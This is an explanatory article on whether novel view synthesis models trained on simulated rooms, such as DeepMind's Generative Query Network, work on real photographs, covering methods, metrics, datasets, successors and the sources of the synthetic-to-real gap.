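# Can scene-rendering models trained on simulated rooms handle real photographs?

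## Learning to draw a scene from a new viewpoint

Novel view synthesis is the task of producing the image a camera would take of a scene from a new position. For example, a program might be given three photographs of a kitchen taken from the doorway and have to draw the view from the window. Researchers in computer vision and graphics have worked on the problem for decades, and for roughly the last ten years they have mostly used neural networks. One well-known early network, DeepMind's Generative Query Network of 2018, learned the task entirely from simulated rooms, mazes and objects. Simulation is useful because a computer can generate as many scenes as researchers want and record the exact camera position in each. Training in simulation does not guarantee that a network can handle photographs of real places, though the question hardly arises for some kinds of model.

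### What goes in and what comes out

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, give a compact definition of the task. The input is a set of context images, each with a description of the camera that took it:

C = {(Iᵢ, gᵢ, Kᵢ), i = 1, …, V}

Here Iᵢ is an image, gᵢ is the camera's pose (where it stood and which way it pointed), Kᵢ holds the lens parameters such as focal length, and V is the number of context images. The user then specifies a target camera, with pose g_T and lens K_T, and the model returns an image:

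I_T = Render[C, g_T, K_T]

To test a model, researchers keep back an image that really does come from the target camera and compare the two.

Images that come with this camera information are called posed images, and the information is harder to get for photographs than for renderings. A graphics engine renders each image from a camera whose settings are specified exactly. For photographs, somebody has to work out the cameras afterwards, usually with structure-from-motion software, which matches points across the pictures and solves for the points' positions and the cameras together. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) used exact cameras for its rendered scenes and estimated ones for its photographed scenes. Some recent models can work without poses, and *LagerNVS* (Szymanowicz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results both with and without known cameras.

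Context images rarely show everything needed to draw a new view. If no image shows the far side of the sofa, the model has to rely on a prior, meaning what it has learned about how scenes usually look. Methods differ mainly in where that prior comes from.

### Fitting one scene, or learning from many

Per-scene fitting builds a separate representation of each scene from that scene's own images. The method of Mildenhall and colleagues, NeRF, represents the scene as a radiance field. This is a function that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, and a small neural network stores it. To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, samples points along it, and adds up their colours:

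colour = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ, with Tᵢ = exp(−Σ_{j<i} σⱼδⱼ)

In this sum, cᵢ is the colour at sample i, σᵢ is the density there, and δᵢ is the distance to the next sample. Tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past everything nearer the camera, so a wall hides what is behind it. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network until its drawings match the input images. In 2020, this training took one to two days per scene on a single graphics processor.

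*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) represents a scene with one to five million soft-edged ellipsoids instead of a neural network. Each ellipsoid has its own position, shape, opacity and direction-dependent colour. The fit starts from the sparse points that structure-from-motion produces. An optimiser then moves, stretches and recolours the ellipsoids, adding more where more detail is needed and occasionally deleting some. To draw a view, the program projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a blurred spot (a splat) and blends the spots in order of depth. Fitting a real scene takes well under an hour, and the program can then draw new views in real time.

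With either method, transfer from simulation to reality is barely an issue. Mildenhall and colleagues point out that the input images of the scene are the whole training set, so a model fitted to photographs of a real kitchen uses no simulated images. The drawback, according to the survey of the field in *GLoD-LVSM* (2026), is that every scene needs a slow optimisation and a dense set of photographs.

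A feed-forward model is optimized only once, in training, on a large number of scenes. Its weights then stay fixed, and it handles a new scene in a single pass. *MegaSynth* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2024) compared feed-forward models with splat fitting on photographs, using 32 low-resolution input views per scene. The feed-forward models took about a tenth of a second, while splat fitting took about five minutes. They were also more accurate on scenes from outside their training data. The better of two models trained only on other real scenes scored 19.9 decibels on the PSNR scale (explained below; higher is better), against 16.5 for splat fitting. Thirty-two views were evidently too few to determine those scenes fully, and what the models had learned from other scenes supplied some of the missing information.

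That prior is also the weak point. If the training scenes were all simulated, the model has learned about carpets, window glare and clutter only from the simulation. *ViewSplat* (2026) notes that per-scene methods refine their representation over thousands of iterations, while feed-forward models cannot correct their first prediction. Per-scene fitting can therefore use the photographs to correct a bad start, but errors a feed-forward model learned in training go straight into its output. *ForeSplat* (2026) describes a persistent quality gap between raw feed-forward splats and a full fit.

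Feed-forward models differ in what they predict. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Advances in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction and View Synthesis*, a survey of the area, some families output a radiance field or a set of splats, which a fixed formula then draws. Others skip the 3D representation and output the picture directly. The view synthesis transformer belongs to this last family, and the model of Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LVSM*, is the standard example. It works like this:

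1. The program computes six numbers for every pixel of every context image, which fix the line in space along which that pixel looks.
2. It cuts the images into small square patches, joins each patch's colours to its line coordinates, and turns the result into a vector, or token.
3. It does the same for the target camera, except that these tokens have line coordinates and no colours.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, passes information among all the tokens through many layers.
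5. A final layer converts each target token into the colours of its patch.

Training compares the model's output with the true image and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model receives no explicit information about depth, surfaces or occlusion. Any geometry it learns comes from its training images, so the choice of those images probably matters a good deal.

### Kinds of synthetic training data

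Synthetic data consists of training images made by a computer rather than taken with a camera. Most of it is rendered, meaning that a graphics engine draws a 3D scene from as many viewpoints as needed. Every view shows the same geometry, and the exact camera poses and depths are known. Generated data comes from an image or video model instead and need not be based on a 3D scene. It can look more like a photograph than a crude rendering does, but two generated views of the same room may show inconsistent contents. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier image-generating models had difficulty keeping views consistent.

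Rendered scenes can be made by artists or generated procedurally. Artists have modelled furnished rooms and individual objects by hand, which gives plausible contents but takes skilled labour. Procedural generation builds scenes automatically from rules and random numbers. In *LRM-Zero*, Xie, Bi and colleagues (2024) assembled training objects from cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones and rings with random textures, without trying to make them resemble anything. Jiang and colleagues did something similar for whole rooms. Some scenes combine the two approaches, with a program scattering ready-made realistic objects at random.

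### Measuring how close a picture comes

Three measures appear in nearly every paper. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, and the unit is the decibel (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so a model that scores d decibels lower than another has 10^(d/10) times the squared error. This is 1.26 times the error for a difference of 1 dB, 1.74 times for 2.4 dB, and about twice for 3 dB.

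The middle figure comes from an actual comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who trained the same model once on photographs and once on their procedural rooms, then tested both versions on realistic indoor renderings. The photograph-trained version had a PSNR of 23.89 dB and the procedural one 21.50 dB. With pixel values from 0 to 1, those scores correspond to squared errors of about 0.0041 and 0.0071. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, the typical pixel error is about 16 levels for the first and 21 for the second. Papers average PSNR over many images, so these conversions describe a typical image and are not exact totals. The procedural version had about 73 percent more squared error, a larger gap than Jiang and colleagues suggest when they call the two versions' performance comparable. The photograph-trained version scored higher even though the test images were renderings, like the other version's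 training images and unlike its own.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small regions in the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS runs both images through a pretrained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more similar, and LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity more closely than PSNR does.

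*From Feed-Forward to Flow* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains why PSNR and LPIPS can disagree. If the context images don't settle whether an edge lies here or slightly to the left, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, which PSNR rewards, is the average of the two possibilities, a blur that matches neither. A single sharp edge looks better but lowers PSNR if it is in the wrong place. The paper modifies LVSM to produce one sharp possibility instead of the average, and compares it with the original on the photographs of RealEstate10K. When the input views constrained the target only weakly, PSNR fell from 19.78 to 17.94 dB while LPIPS improved from 0.331 to 0.275. With more informative views, the conflict mostly disappeared, and the sharper model's PSNR was 0.6 dB higher than the original's.

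The blur also reflects a limit of deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input. *PixWorld* (2026) states that they cannot synthesise content that no input view shows. A poor score on a real room may therefore be due to missing views as much as to the wrong training data, so a fair comparison of two training sets has to give both models the same inputs.

Scores on these measures have risen quickly. On RealEstate10K, Jin and colleagues list 20.43 dB for pixelNeRF, a feed-forward model from 2021, and 29.67 dB for their transformer. Szymanowicz and colleagues reached 31.4 dB in March 2026.

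### Photographs and renderings among the common datasets

The same dozen or so datasets appear repeatedly, and it is not always clear from their names what kind of images they contain. Video frames count as photographs here.

| Dataset | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| RealEstate10K | Photographs | Frames from property videos, mostly smooth camera moves through and around houses |
| ACID | Photographs | Aerial footage of coastlines |
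| DL3DV | Photographs | Varied indoor and outdoor places, with wider camera movement than RealEstate10K |
| ScanNet++ | Photographs | Indoor rooms, with laser scans of their geometry |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | Photographs | Nine densely photographed indoor and outdoor scenes, used mainly for testing |
| Tanks and Temples | Photographs | 21 captures of large objects, buildings and interiors, used mainly for testing |
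| Hypersim | Renderings | Highly realistic indoor scenes with difficult lighting |
| 3D-FRONT | Renderings | Furnished rooms laid out by designers |
| Kubric | Renderings | Realistic object models in random arrangements |
| Objaverse | Renderings | A large collection of mostly human-made 3D objects |
| Google Scanned Objects | Renderings, in the usual tests | 3D scans of about a thousand real objects |

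A good score on renderings is not evidence that a model handles photographs well. Per-scene methods show this most clearly because training on other scenes doesn't affect their results. Kerbl and colleagues' splats averaged 33.32 dB on a standard set of rendered objects, 27.21 on Mip-NeRF 360 and 23.14 on the two Tanks and Temples scenes they used. With the same method, the squared error was about four times as high on Mip-NeRF 360 as on the rendered objects. Kerbl and colleagues point out that the rendered scenes are small, have exact camera parameters and include views from all around. NeRF shows the same pattern, with 31.01 dB on realistic renderings and 26.50 on handheld phone pictures. Because renderings of this sort are easier, a feed-forward model's 30 dB on them doesn't establish how well it would do on photographs.

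Good scores on both synthetic images and photographs do not establish transfer either, because they may come from separate models. Jin and colleagues report 32.36 dB on Google Scanned Objects and 29.67 dB on RealEstate10K, but they trained a separate model for each test, the first on Objaverse renderings and the second on RealEstate10K photographs. Measuring transfer requires training a model on synthetic images and testing it on photographs, preferably alongside a model of the same design trained on photographs.

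Google Scanned Objects is the easiest of these datasets to misread. It contains scans of real objects, and Zhang and colleagues mark it "Real" in their overview. But Xie and colleagues test on images that a graphics engine renders from those scans, at set angles around each object.

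## The Generative Query Network and its simulated rooms

*Neural scene representation and rendering*, published by Eslami, Rezende and colleagues in June 2018, introduced the Generative Query Network (GQN), a feed-forward model that they trained at DeepMind entirely on computer-made scenes. Vision systems of the time mostly learned from hand-labelled images, and the DeepMind group wanted a network that could learn what a scene contains without labels. They gave it only images and the position each was viewed from, because an agent can collect both as it moves around a place. The network had to learn novel view synthesis, which means predicting how a scene looks from a new viewpoint. It can do this well only if its internal description of the scene covers which objects are present and where they stand.

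The GQN stores a scene as a list of numbers, and training alone determines what the numbers mean. The survey *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020) contrasts this with methods whose designers decide in advance how to store a scene, such as a point cloud or a mesh. Like the later view synthesis transformers, the GQN has no built-in rules of perspective, occlusion or lighting.

### From images to a code and back

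The GQN has two parts, a representation network and a generation network. The representation network takes one context image at a time, together with seven numbers for the camera: three for its position, plus the sine and cosine of its yaw and of its pitch. It returns a list of numbers, and the program adds up the lists from all K images:

r = f(x₁, v₁) + f(x₂, v₂) + … + f(x_K, v_K)

Here xₖ is an image, vₖ is its camera, f is the representation network and r is the code for the whole scene. Because r is a sum, the order of the images doesn't matter and their number can vary. The representation network never receives the query camera, so r has to be useful for every possible query view.

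Eslami and colleagues report accurate predictions with an r of only 256 numbers, a 48th of the 12,288 values in a single 64-by-64-pixel colour input image. *A look into generative query networks* (Güney, 2023), a master's thesis that rebuilt the model, describes three designs for the representation network. One of them averages over the image at the end and returns 256 numbers. Another, called Tower, keeps a 16-by-16 grid with 256 features at each position, or 65,536 numbers, over five times as many as the image has. Güney also sees a risk in adding the representations of different images together to form r. Each number in r may carry information about several parts of the scene, so beyond some point further images might interfere with the information already there.

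The generation network draws the requested image from r and the query camera. Often r leaves part of the answer open, for instance when a large object hides whatever stands behind it. Eslami and colleagues handle this with latent variables, random numbers z that stand for the undecided part. Each choice of z gives one possible image, and the probability of an image x is an integral over all the choices:

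g(x | v, r) = ∫ g(x | z, v, r) π(z | v, r) dz

In this formula, v is the query camera and π is a prior in the sense introduced earlier, written as an explicit probability distribution from which the program draws z. When part of a room was hidden in the input images, repeated renderings of that part showed complete objects in varying positions and colours.

The program starts from a blank canvas and draws in a fixed number of steps, usually twelve. At each step it samples a portion of z, passes it with r and v to a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), and adds the result to the canvas. The memory sets the distribution for the next portion of z, so later portions depend on earlier ones. A final layer then converts the canvas into pixel colours.

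According to Eslami and colleagues, the generation network stores what all scenes have in common, such as the exact shape of a robot arm, so the scene representation r needs to hold only what differs between them, such as the angles of the joints. This is probably a handicap with photographs, because the generation network fills in details from the simulation.

### The training objective

Training should make the true image as probable as possible, which means maximizing log g(x | v, r). Nobody can compute the integral over z exactly, and random values of z would rarely fit the true image. Eslami and colleagues therefore use a variational bound, a standard technique that replaces log g(x | v, r) with a lower limit on it.

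The technique needs one more network, which the program uses only in training. This network receives the true image and returns q(z | x, v, r), a distribution concentrated on values of z that would explain that image. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns it into an average over samples from q, written E_q:

log g(x | v, r) = log E_q[ g(x | z, v, r) π(z | v, r) / q(z | x, v, r) ]

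The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log g(x | v, r) ≥ E_q[ log g(x | z, v, r) ] − KL(q ‖ π)

KL(q ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log π over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The left-hand side exceeds the right by the divergence between q and the true distribution of z given the image, so the bound is exact when q matches that distribution.

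Since z comes in T portions, the divergence splits into one term per step. With the sign reversed, so that training minimises it, the bound becomes the loss that Güney writes out:

loss = E_q[ −log N(x; μ, σ²) + Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ πₜ) ]

N is a normal distribution centred on the drawn image μ. Its negative logarithm is the squared pixel error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the first term rewards accurate pixels. σ starts large and shrinks during training, so the model learns the rough layout first and fine detail later.

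The second term is there because q depends on the true image, which is unavailable after training, so the program must then sample z from π. Keeping q close to π during training limits how much the network relies on the true image when it draws. In some of Güney's failed runs, the divergence between q and π stayed high, and the network drew roughly correct figures when z came from q but wrong ones when z came from π.

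In each training step, the program picks a batch of scenes, takes a random number of context images from each, and chooses another image as the target. It computes r, runs the drawing steps, and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the loss.

The distribution π in the formula depends on the query camera, so the program makes a new choice of z for every view. *ROOTS* (2020) points out that different views of the same scene can therefore be inconsistent. A hidden object could be drawn as a cube from the left and a cone from the right. *NeRF-VAE* (2021) attributes geometrical inconsistencies in the GQN's images to its convolutional networks, which don't have 3D geometry built in, and uses a radiance field like NeRF's instead.

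### Rooms, a robot arm and mazes

All the training scenes were procedurally generated. The basic environment in the released collection, Google DeepMind's *gqn-datasets*, is a square room, 7 units by 7, that contains one to three objects. The generator picks the wall texture from five options, the floor texture from three, and each object's shape from seven: box, sphere, cylinder, capsule, cone, icosahedron and triangle. It also randomises the positions and colours of the objects and the lights. In the easiest version the camera moves on a fixed ring and always faces the centre of the room, while in the harder versions it moves freely.

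A second environment has a simulated Jaco robot arm with nine joints in the middle of such a room, beside one coloured ball. Other environments contain a single figure made of five or seven coloured cubes, which the camera circles at a fixed distance. The mazes come from a game engine and have one or two rooms and several corridors on a 7-by-7 grid, with random wall and floor textures.

Tobin and Abbeel (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Neural Rendering*, note that every dataset except the free-camera rooms has images of 64 by 64 pixels or less. *Sequential View Synthesis with Transformer* (2020) puts the ring-camera set at 2 million rooms, and Güney counts roughly 800,000 figures in the five-cube set. During training, the network received fewer than five images of each room.

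### Results, and what counted as a new scene

Eslami and colleagues tested the trained network on rooms left out of its training set. Given one or a few images of a room, it drew other views that they describe as mostly indistinguishable from the true renderings. The shadows fell consistently, and when two images covered different parts of a room, the code combined them. In the mazes, the network's uncertainty about the layout almost disappeared after about five images. They also trained a separate generator to draw a maze from above using the code from first-person views, and its floor plans were highly accurate.

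The group used a simulated robot arm to test whether the code r helps in learning to act. They first trained a GQN on random arm positions seen from random viewpoints. They then used reinforcement learning to train a controller that received r instead of raw pixels and had to move the arm to the ball. The controller reached its full performance with about a quarter as many interactions as a standard method that learned from pixels, not counting the images used to train the GQN. With some settings the pixel-based method did slightly better in the end, possibly because r had lost details that mattered for the task. The code helped most when the controller's camera was moving.

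Whether the GQN handles new scenes depends on what "new" means. Tobin and Abbeel write the goal of training as an average over scenes s drawn from a distribution p(S). For the GQN, p(S) is the distribution of rooms that the room generator produces, and the test rooms are drawn from the same distribution. Eslami and colleagues found no noticeable difference in likelihood between training and test rooms, and concluded that the network had not overfitted. This is good evidence that it did not memorise individual rooms, but it does not show how the network would handle rooms that the generator could never produce.

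A held-out room was new in its positions, colours and lighting, but the network had almost certainly trained many times on the same combination of walls, floor and shapes. Each room had one to three objects of seven possible shapes, which gives 119 possible sets if shapes may repeat. Fifteen pairings of wall and floor raise this to 1,785 combinations, so each combination occurs over a thousand times on average in the 2 million training rooms.

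One experiment went beyond the training distribution. The group trained a GQN on spheres of every colour except red, and on red objects of other shapes, and then asked it for a red sphere. According to Güney, the network drew one correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time and otherwise produced a red cylinder. The code evidently stores colour and shape separately to some degree. This is real generalisation, but the training data already contained spheres and red objects, so only the combination was new.

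Güney also ran harder tests on networks trained on the five-cube figures. On greyscale versions of the same figures, a GQN of the original design produced an image that resembled the true one in neither structure nor colour. Güney's variant, which draws at three resolutions in turn, got most of the shape right but rendered dark grey as green and light grey as purple. When the test figures had seven cubes, all the networks produced related but inaccurate images, which looked as though the figure had been built from five cubes. The original design had an average SSIM score of 0.74 over 32 scenes. These tests are small, and Güney stopped training at 300,000 steps, although the learning-rate schedule runs to 1.6 million, so a fully trained GQN might do better. Still, removing colour or adding two cubes is a minor change compared with going from a rendered room to a photographed one.

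The thesis also shows how hard the model was to train. Güney could not get it to work with 15,000 scenes of simple three-cube figures at 32 by 32 pixels, whatever the settings, but it worked with 300,000 such scenes.

### Why DeepMind stayed with synthetic scenes

Eslami and colleagues say they used only synthetic environments because they needed controlled analysis, suitable real datasets were scarce, and generative modelling was limited on the hardware of the day.

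The experiments required close control over the scenes. To find out whether the code separates colour from shape, the group changed an object's colour, kept everything else in the scene fixed, and compared the codes. They could also withhold red spheres from the training set by changing a setting. Doing either with photographs of furnished rooms would be nearly impossible. Training also required several images with known cameras from each of a very large number of scenes. Hardware was another limit. According to *Predicting Novel Views Using Generative Adversarial Query Network* (2019), the original model needed four graphics processors for a batch of 36 target images, at the small sizes given above.

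None of these three reasons for not trying photographs is evidence of how the model would have performed on them. The group argued that their environments, though visually simple, contain many of the basic difficulties of vision, such as occlusion, partial views and many objects in varying combinations. That is fair for layout, but it hardly applies to materials, clutter or camera noise, where a room with five possible wall textures is least like a real one.

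The *Science* paper *Neural scene representation and rendering* anticipates investigating "images of naturalistic scenes" as new data becomes available and generative models improve. In DeepMind's announcement of the same title, Eslami and Rezende (2018) acknowledge that the method has many limitations compared with traditional computer vision and had so far worked only on synthetic scenes. They also mention new sources of data and better hardware as the way to higher-resolution images of real places. This suggests they had in mind training a GQN on photographs. Neither text predicts that a network trained on the simulated rooms would work on photographs unchanged.

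### Successors up to 2022

Most of the direct successors changed the network and kept the simulated scenes. Tobin and Abbeel started from the summed code. The convolutional layers that produce it mainly combine neighbouring pixels, so information from distant parts of a context image may never reach the place in the new view where it belongs. Their remedy uses a fact of camera geometry. Anything visible at a given pixel of the query view lies somewhere along the line of sight through that pixel. From a context camera, this line of sight appears as a straight line across the image, known as the epipolar line. A 3-by-3 matrix F, computed from the two cameras alone, gives the line for any pixel y:

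F y = (a, b, c), and the line is a h + b w + c = 0

Here h and w are the row and column in the context image. For each position in the new view, the network collects the features along the matching line, weights them by relevance, and adds the result to the usual sum. On an n by n grid, it compares n candidates for each position rather than n².

Tobin and Abbeel also built three harder datasets. One shows a robot hand holding a lettered block, another shows a jointed humanoid figure in random poses, and the third shows rooms with objects from ShapeNet, a database of 3D models. The average pixel error fell by half on the hand scenes, from 10.99 to 5.47. Those scenes derive from a dataset with deliberately randomised appearance, which OpenAI made to transfer robot control from simulation to a real hand. But Tobin and Abbeel trained and tested their image-drawing network only on renderings.

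Memory was also a practical obstacle to using their method on photographs. The features the method gathers amount to about 8 million numbers per context image at 128 by 128 pixels. That count grows with the cube of the image's width, so at 512 pixels it would be about 540 million, or some 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

Phong Nguyen-Ha and colleagues modified the GQN twice. In *Predicting Novel Views Using Generative Adversarial Query Network*, they tried to reduce blur by adding a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the GQN's images from true ones. They trained the GQN to produce images that the discriminator would classify as true. To keep training stable, they added a loss that compared the discriminator's internal responses to the two kinds of image. SSIM on held-out ring-camera rooms rose from 0.742 for the plain GQN to 0.815 with the discriminator alone and 0.865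 with both changes. They used half of DeepMind's rooms and a smaller network that fitted on one graphics processor. Because the "true" images were renderings, the discriminator pushed the network towards sharper simulated rooms but not towards photographic realism.

*Sequential View Synthesis with Transformer* replaced the single scene code with several. A transformer compares the codes of the context images and updates each one using the others. During training, the network renders the context views in order of their distance from the query camera before it renders the target. An optional mask hides some of the inputs at each of these stages. The table shows average pixel errors on three sets of rendered rooms (lower is better); the figures for the GQN and epipolar attention come from Tobin and Abbeel.

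| Test rooms | GQN | Epipolar attention | Transformer, with mask | Transformer, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring camera | 7.40 | 3.59 | 2.31 | 3.30 |
| Free camera | 12.44 | 12.05 | 11.65 | 9.25 |
| ShapeNet objects | 10.12 | 6.59 | 5.28 | 6.31 |

Progress was much slower with the free camera. Tobin and Abbeel explain that with this camera, the objects in the target view are often absent from all the context images, so better matching between views helps little. The errors also vary widely from scene to scene. For the GQN on these rooms, the standard deviation of the error is larger than the average.

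The transformer version also did well with little data. Trained on about 3,150 ring-camera rooms, it had an average error of 1.92 on the held-out rooms from the same set, compared with 3.56 for the Scene Representation Network, a competing model with a built-in 3D structure. Güney's failures with 15,000 scenes may therefore have been due as much to unstable training as to an inherent need for more data. As with the other successors, all the training and test rooms in these comparisons were rendered.

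Mehdi Sajjadi and colleagues at Google brought real photographs into this line of work with the Scene Representation Transformer, published in 2022. In their model, a transformer processes patches from all the context images together and returns a set of vectors, without summing them into one r. For each pixel of the new view, a second transformer uses the line of sight through that pixel to gather the relevant information from the set. Sajjadi and colleagues dropped the latent variables and trained the model to minimise squared error, which makes it deterministic. It can also work without camera poses for the context images.

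Researchers tested the model on Google Street View photographs as well as rendered scenes, and it could draw new views of real streets, but they had trained it on Street View photographs for that test. Eslami and Rezende had hoped in 2018 that a network of this general kind would learn from real images, and this model did. It remained unknown how a copy trained only on renderings would have handled the same streets.

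## How a rendered room differs from a photograph

A view synthesis model trained on rendered rooms can do badly on photographs for four reasons. Surfaces and light may look different (appearance), and the rooms may hold different objects in different arrangements (content). The cameras may be placed, moved and zoomed differently (camera), and their recorded poses may be wrong (annotation). The synthetic-to-real gap is the combined effect of all four. Replacing renderings with photographs changes all of them at once, so a drop in PSNR doesn't show which ones caused it.

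The same difficulty arises in the opposite direction. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) applied the transformer of Jin and colleagues, trained on real indoor video, to images from a robot simulator, and the model's output got worse. The paper attributes this to the simulator's lighting, textures and materials, and also to its camera arrangement. The simulator pairs a fixed camera with one on the robot's wrist, whereas the training videos had smooth camera paths. The paper does not measure the two effects separately.

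### Appearance

The colours in a photograph depend on both the room and the camera. *EvenSplat* (2026) distinguishes the camera's exposure changes between shots, which alter the brightness of the whole picture, from the light of a flash or side window, which brightens only part of the scene. *PPISP* (2026) adds white balance, vignetting (darkening towards the corners) and the sensor's response curve to the list of camera effects. A graphics engine normally uses the same camera settings for every view of a room, so this variation appears only if someone programs it in.

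Variation of this kind matters because view synthesis depends on recognising the same surface in several images. The resulting errors are clearest in per-scene fitting. The photographs in Tanks and Temples have different, unknown exposures, and *PAGaS* (2026) reports that large exposure shifts between neighbouring views cause errors in methods that locate points by matching colours. In *Dehaze-then-Splat* (2026), a generative model removed smoke from each frame separately, which left the colours inconsistent between frames. The optimiser widened the splats to average over the conflicting colours, and this blurred the new views. In worse cases, textures flickered, surfaces drifted, and stray blobs appeared in empty space.

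If the context photographs differ in exposure and the user specifies only the target camera's pose and lens, nothing determines how bright the new view should be, either. A model trained to minimise squared error would probably return an average brightness. For per-scene fitting, *PPISP* uses a controller to predict the exposure and white balance of each new view, much as an automatic camera would.

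Glass, mirrors and polished floors cause a different problem, because their colours change with the viewpoint even when the camera settings don't. As the camera moves, a reflection in a window shifts across the glass as though the reflected objects were behind it. A model trained only on matt surfaces hasn't learned to distinguish the reflection from real objects behind the glass.

### Content

Content matters most where the context images don't show part of a room and the model has to rely on its prior. This happens more often in cluttered rooms, because objects hide more of the room.

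Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, counted the objects in several collections of indoor scenes. Scans of real buildings in the HM3DSem collection average 327.5 objects each, and ProcTHOR's procedurally generated homes average 74.7. The Generative Query Network's rooms had three at most. The new dataset's 211 houses, which people designed by hand, average 329.7 objects, about as many as the scans, but the houses are larger. Per square metre of walkable floor, the scans have about 2.9 objects, the hand-designed houses 1.3 and ProcTHOR's homes 1.1, so even the hand-designed houses are much emptier than real ones.

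Objects are also arranged differently in simulated rooms than in real ones. Khanna and colleagues recorded which kinds of object stand within a metre of each other in simulated houses and compared the results with the HM3DSem scans. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the hand-designed houses and 0.08 for ProcTHOR, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Cameras

The camera numbers given to the Generative Query Network cannot represent a phone tilted sideways or a wide-angle lens. Later transformers receive coordinates for each pixel's line of sight, which capture both, but the values for a real camera may fall outside the range in the training data.

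Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding*, compared ways of giving a transformer its camera information. Line coordinates depend on where the origin of the coordinate system happens to be. Their alternative describes the relation between each pair of cameras. If Tᵢ is the matrix that converts world coordinates to those of camera i, and Kᵢ holds its lens parameters, the transformer uses

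P₁P₂⁻¹ = K₁ T₁ T₂⁻¹ K₂⁻¹

Shifting or rotating the world coordinates multiplies each T on the right by the same matrix W. W cancels in T₁W(T₂W)⁻¹ = T₁T₂⁻¹, so the arbitrary origin no longer matters. The unit of length still matters, because changing it scales the distance between the cameras.

On RealEstate10K, small versions of Jin and colleagues' transformer scored 20.48 dB with line coordinates and 22.80 dB with the pairwise description. With about a hundred times the compute, the pairwise description's advantage shrank from 2.3 to 0.9 dB. Li and colleagues then zoomed each image by a random factor between 1 and 3, in both training and testing. A pairwise method that omits the lens parameters fell from 22.51 to 15.77 dB, while their own method fell only to 21.42 dB.

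They also tested focal lengths up to five times those in training, and line coordinates did consistently worse than the pairwise methods. *HRoPE* (2026) repeats the zoom test and also tests input frames further apart than in training and target views that lie outside the stretch between the inputs. All these tests use camera changes that ordinary photographers make, and the RealEstate10K experiments involve no simulated images. The camera can therefore differ from those in training even when every image is a real photograph.

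### Annotation

Photographs come with estimated camera poses, and an error in the pose misplaces everything in the picture. In an image 256 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree error in the camera's direction shifts the centre by about 4 pixels.

*FlexSplat* (2026) measured the effect of camera pose errors by adding random rotations to the context cameras of a feed-forward splat model, using four views each of 250 scanned objects. An error of 1 degree lowered PSNR from 29.73 to 29.51 dB. An error of 5 degrees lowered it to 27.64 dB, about 62 percent more squared error than with no added rotation. The paper attributes the mild loss at small angles to each splat combining evidence from all the views, so that errors partly average out. In *SG-Splat* (2026), which compares models that estimate their own poses from real photographs, bad poses cause blurred detail, distorted geometry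 and missing structures. *CF-Splat* (2026) gives a similar account of per-scene fitting, where the splats' shapes and colours change to compensate for contradictions between misplaced views.

In practice, scale may be a bigger problem than rotation. In *Frame-Consistent Feed-Forward 3D Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Unposed Images*, Viruthshaan and Rodrigo (2026) fed camera poses from one pretrained network into another that predicts splats, and checked the poses against structure-from-motion on 107 real scenes. The median rotation error was 1.6 degrees, but the distances between cameras were wrong by a large factor that was consistent within each dataset. After their corrections, and without retraining, the pipeline reached 22.47 dB, within 0.51 dB of its score with structure-from-motion poses. Photographs alone cannot determine the absolute size of a room, since a perfect doll's house would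 produce the same pictures. A model trained on rooms that are always 7 units wide could therefore receive real rooms at a very different scale.

Even the reference poses of real datasets contain errors. *YoNoSplat* (2025) found that with six input views, its model did better using poses it estimated itself than using the supplied "ground-truth" poses, though the supplied poses helped with 12 or 24 views. *Triangulation-Free Bundle Adjustment with Graduated Non-Convexity for Camera Pose Refinement* (2026) fitted splats to 18 scenes using several sets of poses. In five scenes, poses refined from a phone's tracking gave better images than the dataset's reference poses.

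Simulation has an advantage for training because the target image always matches its camera pose. If the target pose is wrong, the model is penalised for drawing edges in the right place, which encourages blur. But training only on exact poses doesn't prepare the model for inexact ones.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Machine learning theory has a general result about training on one kind of data and testing on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The training data come from a source distribution S and the test data from a target distribution T. For every classifier h in the class H under consideration,

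ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the fractions of source and target examples that h gets wrong. The divergence d compares how often two classifiers h and h′ disagree on the two kinds of data, for the pair where the difference is greatest:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

The last term, λ, is the combined error on both domains of the best single classifier h*, the one that minimises ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

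On the target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h disagrees with h*, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate of disagreement. Moving from target to source data changes that rate by at most ½ d. On the source data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities proves the bound. If d is estimated from a finite sample, the bound needs another term for the uncertainty in that estimate.

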